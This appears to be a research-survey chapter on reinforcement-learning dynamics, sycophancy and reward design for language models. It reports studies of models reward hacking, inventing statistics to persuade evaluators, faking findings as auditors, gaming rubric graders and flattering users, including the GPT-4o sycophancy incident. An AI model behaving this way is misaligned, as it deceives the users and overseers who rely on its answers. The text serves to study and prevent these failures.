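Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with a simpler mathematical model. In that model, the less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied training had to be for it to dominate.

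If a run's 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 kinds, it has about 10. A strategy that works on every task has 10,000 chances in either case, so variety increases its advantage over the trick.

This complicates the case for broad training, but it doesn't justify narrow prompts. Reading the question carefully and checking facts also work across many tasks, so variety should favor those habits too. The danger comes from rewards that are wrong in the same way everywhere. In RLHF, one reward model usually scores every prompt. If it overrates confident answers on every subject, a confident tone earns extra reward on all of them, and a wider range of prompts will not remove the error. This is a weaker problem than reward-seeking, because the policy can learn that tone without representing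 its grader.

The o3 results are only indirect evidence about rewards based on human preferences. Coding tasks often contain clear clues about what the grader will check, such as unit tests, while an ordinary chat prompt contains few. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of rewards in conversation, but they tested coding models. The KL penalty in RLHF may also make such a strategy less likely to spread than in a long training run without the penalty.

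Developers can discourage a bad general strategy by adding prompts on which it loses reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or claim conclusions it had not established. Comparing two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. The team also had to include harmless targets, because otherwise the model raised too many false alarms. The RLHF equivalent would be to include prompts where the confident answer is wrong and the best answer admits uncertainty.

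It may also be possible to predict which behaviors will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that a behavior's growth depends on how common it is after SFT and how much advantage it has under the reward. In one batch, its gain is proportional to the share of answers that show it multiplied by their average advantage. This product is 0.03 for a behavior in 2% of answers with an average advantage of 1.5, but 0.02 for one in 20% of answers with an average advantage of 0.1, so the rarer behavior gains more. A developer could therefore sample the SFT model before reinforcement learning, look for invented citations or remarks about the grader, and check how the reward model scores them. Those that score highly deserve attention even if they are rare, because they could become common.

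Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers scale up reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their own situation. They warn that it may be hard to train away, because penalizing bad behavior may change only what the model believes will earn reward.

Other experiments give some reason for optimism. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems built to study how models learn to cheat. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the team expected, possibly because Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer cheating from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models transferred it much more readily.

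Good behavior can generalize in the same way. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model for traits such as truthfulness. Its behavior improved in subjects left out of training and on separate alignment tests, reproducing an earlier OpenAI result. The other models they tried improved much less, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

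## Wrong answers that people prefer

People sometimes choose the wrong answer, and then even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward mistakes. Having people compare checkpoints won't reveal this problem, because the win rate can rise along with the errors. Overoptimization is a different problem, in which the reward model overrates answers people would reject.

A judge may prefer a wrong answer for two reasons. The judge may overlook the error, as when someone without medical training picks the more confidently stated of two drug doses. Or the judge may like the error, often because it agrees with what the user already believes. Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Extra time and reference material help judges catch errors they would otherwise overlook, but help less when a judge finds agreement more pleasant than correction.

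### Errors that judges overlook

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

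The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests evaluators tended to write. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

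| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

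The evaluators' comments help explain the results. One model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for believing it. After training, wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The model's earlier program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

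A later review of the code casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have as large an effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Because it could not find the right answer, it could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

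Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they put the short passages back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older setup as well as on the missing text. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluations. About 30–35% of the programming prompts were also cut short, which is a less severe problem.

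Wen and colleagues defend the design as realistic in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, and that many companies also cut long inputs.

The human results still show that a policy trained this way can fool careful evaluators. But the size of the effect probably reflects the lack of necessary evidence during training more than RLHF in general. Evidence can easily be missing in the same way when an assistant handles many kinds of input. For example, a user may attach a 200-page contract that the reward model cannot process in full. For each kind of prompt, developers should check that the policy, the reward model and the judges all have enough information to identify the right answer.

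### Agreement in the preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided early evidence of sycophancy. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which tended to adapt their answers to what the user said. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

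To find out why, the team analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although people also favored truthful answers. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy. But some kinds were present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed too.

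Agreeing with users is often correct, however, because many of them are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore graded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 8.6 points. In both datasets, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

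In the harmful cases, where users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where judges slightly preferred more critical answers. Human judges therefore do not always favor flattery. But even when the agreement they reward is justified, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and apply this to users who are wrong.

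### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a given reward makes sycophancy worse. Suppose the user now asks, "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney." The reward model has learned to give agreement higher scores, so answer C ("The capital of Australia is Sydney") scores 2.5 instead of 0. A and B still score 2 and 1. For simplicity, assume the user's guess does not affect the reference model, which still gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

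With β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by e^*r* still gives 1.48 for A and 0.82 for B, but C's product rises from 0.50 to 6.09 (0.5 × e^2.5). Dividing by the new total of 8.38 gives C a probability of about 0.73. The table compares the same training with and without the hint.

| Policy | Share of C without the hint | Share of C with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% |
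| Ideal, β = 5 | 43% | 55% |
| Ideal, β = 1 | 18% | 73% |
| Ideal, β = 0.5 | 4% | 85% |

A policy can therefore become much more accurate on neutral questions while becoming less accurate for users who start with a mistaken belief. A test with only neutral questions would show only the improvement.

The general rule follows from the same calculation. Let *p* be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(*r*/β) over those answers, and *m*₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the β used here, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimization. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

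*p* × *m*₁ / (*p* × *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m*₀)

Subtracting *p* gives the change:

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*p* × *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m*₀)

Agreement rises exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀, that is, when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. In the example, *m*₁ is e^2.5 = 12.18 and *m*₀ is (0.2 × e² + 0.3 × e¹) / 0.5 = 4.59, so agreement rises by 0.23.

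The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes the effect small when the reference model almost always gives the same answer. If it wrote C 1% of the time, the same scores would raise C's share to only 2.6%. Hints therefore do the most harm on subjects where the model's answers vary.

Agreement can rise even when the reward model gives its highest score to a correct answer. Suppose C scores 1.6, between B and A. Light training favors C because A and B average only 1.4 under the reference model, so C's share rises to 51% at β = 5 and 52% at β = 1. At β = 0.5, A's higher score matters more, and C's share falls to 48%. If a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores, agreement can instead fall under light training and rise under stronger training. A result from one training strength may therefore not hold at another.

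Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule but uses an answer's rank instead of its score. With the hint, C has the highest score, so best-of-4 returns it unless none of the four samples is C. That happens 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time, so the program returns C 94% of the time, up from 6% without the hint.

### From judges' choices to a tilted reward

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favor agreement. The Bradley-Terry model converts how often judges choose one answer over another into a gap between the two answers' scores. With a score of 2.5, C would be 0.5 above A and 1.5 above B, so judges would choose it over A 62% of the time and over B 82% of the time. The average gap, weighted by how often the reference model writes A and B, is 1.1. Shapira and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices exactly, this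 average equals the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting answers. If it is positive, light training increases agreement.

Counting how often judges prefer agreement to correction can mislead about the effect of training. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 1 point above the correction, while the tenth is so offensive that it scores 10 points below. Judges would choose agreement about 66% of the time, but the average gap would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so light training would slightly reduce agreement.

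This bias favors whichever view the user expresses. Judges might prefer an answer that praises a tax when the user supports it and one that attacks the tax when the user opposes it. Balancing the two sides of a debate in the training data would not remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and results were similar across the three reward models.

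In best-of-*N* sampling with another language model, increasing *N* made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others. A related policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the instructions used to produce agreeing and correcting answers may also have changed their tone. Some of the measured preference for agreement could instead be a preference for warmth or confidence. The reward models were also small compared with those that leading companies use. Still, developers can run the same test on their own reward model before training a policy, and can measure how it scores answers the policy itself writes.

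### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

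OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. To see how a useful signal can have this effect, suppose the main reward gives answer A 2 points and wrong answer C 0, while a signal based on user approval gives A 1 point and C 4. If user approval makes up 20% of the total, A scores 1.8 and C scores 0.8. If it makes up 50%, A scores 1.5 and C scores 2, so training now favors the wrong answer.

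Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, had looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI considered their concerns but released the update because of the good test results, a decision it later called wrong.

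The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release procedure and said that problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality could now block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

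The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Users who enjoy agreement will give it a thumbs-up in training and prefer it in a trial. Catching this kind of error requires at least one test that measures whether the answers are right, regardless of whether users like them.

### Remedies and their limits

It may help to have answers judged by people who didn't write the prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who judge answers to their own prompts are more likely to reward agreement because they favor answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, which someone else is less likely to share. They did not test this conjecture. The difference between Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment is consistent with it, but those datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions.

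Independent judges can still share a misconception or miss an error. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, crowd workers chose between a response that convincingly agreed with someone else's mistake and one that helpfully corrected it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was difficult. The workers could not look anything up, which made the task harder than it needs to be in practice. A developer could use judges who did not write the prompts and also give them sources.

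An easier measure is to add an exchange to the reward model's input in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. When Sharma and colleagues did this with the Claude 2 reward model, best-of-N sampling produced less sycophancy than with the original input, but the reward model still fell well short of one that always ranked truthful answers highest.

An *agreement penalty* subtracts points from answers that endorse a false belief. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. They prove that the required penalty for each prompt is

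penalty = β × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example, it is ln(12.18 / 4.59) ≈ 0.98. C's score falls from 2.5 to 1.52, and its share returns to 50%. A has 32% and B has 18%, so the policy still benefits from the reward model's preference for a concise answer.

Preventing an increase still leaves half of the answers wrong, however, while the same training without the hint would reduce the share to 18%. To match this, the penalty would have to remove the full 2.5 points. A separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so the team suggests a single penalty for all false-belief prompts, which will be too strong for some and too weak for others.

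The penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement, including agreement implied by what an answer leaves out, and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Without the latter, the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The model may also learn to evade detection by endorsing the user's view less openly. Shapira and colleagues analyzed the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

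Rewards can also depend on truth instead of preference. If a response can be checked against a known answer or a test, its reward stays the same whatever the user believes. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to achieve something similar without known answers. The model answers a true-or-false question several times while the user presses for one side. Each time, it also predicts how common each answer will be across all its responses. The reward, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, favors answers that are more common than predicted.

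For example, if every response predicts that 40% of the group will say "true" but 60% do, each "true" earns ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 and each "false" earns ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions. When the team removed this part, the method stopped reducing sycophancy. With both parts, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

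Those results were comparable to those of two existing methods that train on correct answers, but the new method used considerably more computation. It also relies on the model's own beliefs, so it can discourage a model from abandoning what it believes, but the reward won't correct a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital. The main results are for true-or-false questions, so they provide little evidence about personal advice, where a short answer can't resolve the question.

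Replacing human judges with an AI model does not necessarily solve the problem either. In an experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Claude Opus wrote grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The team trained versions of a small Llama model to satisfy the criteria for 20 such values, and others to satisfy criteria for the opposite values. On average, the models trained on the original values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference is modest, especially as the team had chosen values likely to cause trouble, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training.

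### How sycophantic recent models are

The same study compared 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced. An AI grader, which matched human judgments about 92% of the time, marked whether each answer agreed with the claim when it should have challenged it. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models among the lowest. This range suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on how developers train a model, and that preference training does not inevitably cause it.

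Users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement received inappropriate agreement at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. The unwilling users may also be the ones who most need a correction.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of sycophancy for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore be more sycophantic than it appears in tests that give it no information about them. The profiles and messages were artificial and designed to provoke agreement, so the percentages do not estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

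Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A test that counts only wrongful agreement would miss this increase, and would give a perfect score to a model that disagreed with everyone. Developers should test models with both users who are right and users who are wrong, and count wrongful disagreement as well as wrongful agreement.

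## Adding rewards that check correctness

People sometimes prefer wrong answers, and collecting more comparisons cannot correct this, so high accuracy also requires rewards that depend on whether an answer is right. What can be checked depends on the input.

| Kind of input | Example | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically checkable | Write a function that sorts a list | A test or a known answer |
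| Checkable against written criteria | Recommend a treatment for a patient | A list of requirements and a model that grades each one |
| A matter of judgment | Write a toast for a friend's wedding | Human preference |

A program can check only part of what many requests ask for. If a toast has to be under 100 words, a program can count the words, but only people can judge whether it is touching.

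### Tests and known answers

For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the function the policy wrote on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass, or sometimes the fraction that pass. Training then works as before, except that it needs no reward model or labelers.

Rewards that check correctness work well for mathematics and code. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 competition problems. Its score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on the MATH500 test, and from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a programming test, although the training problems included almost no programming. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of problems, so better formatting does not explain all of the improvement.

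A reward of 1 means only that the checker accepted the answer, and the definitions in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separate acceptance from correctness. If a sorting function is tested only on the list 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes without sorting anything, and reinforcement learning will make such functions more common. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some models used as judges accept meaningless symbols or a generic opening to a line of reasoning, and checks of the final answer accept correct results reached through invalid steps.

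Researchers disagree about how much training makes this worse. *Wrong the Same Way* describes one group of studies in which reinforcement learning still works despite checker errors, and any cheating comes from the base model. In another group, training amplifies cheating that began with a small amount of contaminated data. The results may differ partly because a systematic error rewards the same trick every time, whereas random errors don't favor any particular behavior.

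Developers can look for systematic errors in the checker before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. For the sorting task, the developer could submit functions that return a fixed list or print the expected output. If any of them earns a reward, the task needs hidden tests on other lists.

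### A rubric for a medical question

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) includes one for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

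Suppose the policy writes two answers. The thorough one works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq. The short one recommends 150 mEq and explains that a partial correction is safer, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Thorough, wrong dose | Short, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
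| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | 2 | No | No |
| Omits the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **8/23 = 0.35** | **10/23 = 0.43** |

A language model called the grader decides yes or no on each criterion. The scores follow the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and the absolute value of the weight of each negative criterion it avoids. Its score is this total divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

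The short answer scores only slightly higher. The thorough answer partly meets two more criteria, because it shows the steps without noting the lower dose and mentions severe acidosis without urging caution. If a lenient grader accepted both, the thorough answer would score 13/23, or 0.57, and training would then favor the dangerous dose.

### What rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, guided by reference answers. They then trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO. The best version gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded this test,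 which may have inflated the gain. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, the improvement was up to 7%.

In a second experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
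| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A model can therefore write rubrics about as useful as human-written ones if it has a good answer to work from. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked less well than using a separate rubric for each question.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to everyday instructions. For each of 130,000 instructions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. It then graded two new answers on each item, averaging 25 scores to reduce noise. When code could check an item, such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, the team averaged the program's result with the model's score.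 The answer with the higher total became the preferred one in a pair for DPO.

The table compares this with other feedback for the same 7-billion-parameter model. InFoBench covers more open-ended instructions than IFEval.

| Feedback | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
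| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Without a checklist, the judge made the model worse on both tests. The paper's title is too strong for general conversation, because a reward model from Skywork produced a much better score on AlpacaEval. In early checklist training, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the team added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

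### How rubrics fail

Mahmoud and colleagues studied such failures systematically. They trained the same Qwen model with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the results. On medical answers, the weak grader's judgments matched the panel's on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong grader's on 92.1%.

The difference grew during training. For each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that its grader marked as newly satisfied and measured the share on which all three panel models disagreed with the grader. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The policy trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving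 at the end of training.

The most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient grader did with the bicarbonate dose. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, so using a stronger grader reduced the number of errors but didn't eliminate any type. Criteria should be easier to grade if each contains only one requirement.

Even accurate grading didn't guarantee better answers. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

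The cause is probably what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the negative criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. But they used HealthBench, where about three-quarters of the weight also rewards inclusion, so the test could easily have missed the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used only AI judges, but their results still justify the precaution of having experts compare some answers without seeing the rubric.

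*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the policy to succeed with a fixed template, but it cannot add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

### Feedback from AI models

Using a model as a judge goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a method for making assistants less harmful without human labels for harmfulness. People wrote a short list of principles. In the first stage, the model answered provocative prompts, criticized its answers using a principle from the list, and rewrote them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

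Current systems often replace the fixed principles with criteria specific to each prompt. Checking answers against these criteria takes far more judgments than people could supply. *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, averages more than 30 criteria for each medical or writing prompt. Grading 16 answers to such a prompt takes more than 480 decisions on average.

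AI judges also apply the same instructions every time. Giving them rubrics makes training results depend less on which judge the developer can afford. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, the policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them.

Averaging 25 scores from one model reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct a false belief that affects most of the scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and length among the weaknesses that policies exploit. The policy and the judge may also share blind spots if they come from the same model family.

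Some criteria are safer to delegate to a model than others. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, a model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 on factual criteria but only 0.78 on how well the answer delivered the advice. A developer can compare model and human scores on a small sample before deciding which criteria still need people.

### Helping people judge

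AI can also help people make better judgments themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

The team ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people check just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

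Showing people the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages for these difficult sentences raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Also showing its reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but people followed wrong verdicts too often, which canceled the benefit. With majority votes from people who saw only the evidence, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%.

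In a later round, the evidence no longer helped raters, who had more practice and reached 82.7% on their own. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers should therefore keep measuring whether an assistant helps, especially as their labelers gain experience.

Other kinds of assistance have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Earlier studies found that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. A one-round version did not help Jain and colleagues' raters.

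### Combining the rewards

The simplest way to combine rewards is to choose the type of reward that suits each prompt. *CONCUR* (2026) uses equal shares of mathematics, code, precise instruction and writing prompts. For mathematics, the main reward is given for a correct answer. For code, it is the share of tests passed, and for precise instructions and writing, it is the weighted share of criteria met.

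Routing is not enough when one answer has to be both correct and pleasant, so many developers use a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose a correctness check has a weight of 0.7 and a preference reward model has a weight of 0.3. For a question about Australia's capital, the plain answer "Canberra" gets 1 for correctness and 2 from the reward model, for a total of 1.3. A friendly, well-formatted answer that names Sydney gets 0 and 5, for a total of 1.5, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward.

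| Answer | Weighted sum | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Charming and wrong | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0 |

Although correctness has more than twice the weight, the wrong answer gets the higher weighted sum because the reward model's scores cover a wider range. A gate rewards style only if the answer is correct. Yin and colleagues corrected for the wider range by dividing the reward model's scores by 20. In this example, that would give the right answer 0.73 and the wrong one 0.075.

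Rescaling may not be enough with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group. Suppose a policy writes four wrong answers to a hard problem, and one of them earns a small bonus for brevity. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the short answer's advantage is 1.73. With a bonus of 0.5, its advantage would still be 1.73. On problems the policy never solves, the weight of the bonus therefore has no effect, and the policy learns only to be brief.

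*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model received one reward for answering a mathematics problem correctly and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The middle column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Solved in four attempts | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 tokens |
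| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 tokens |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 tokens |
| Brevity pays only if correct | 58.1% | 175 tokens |

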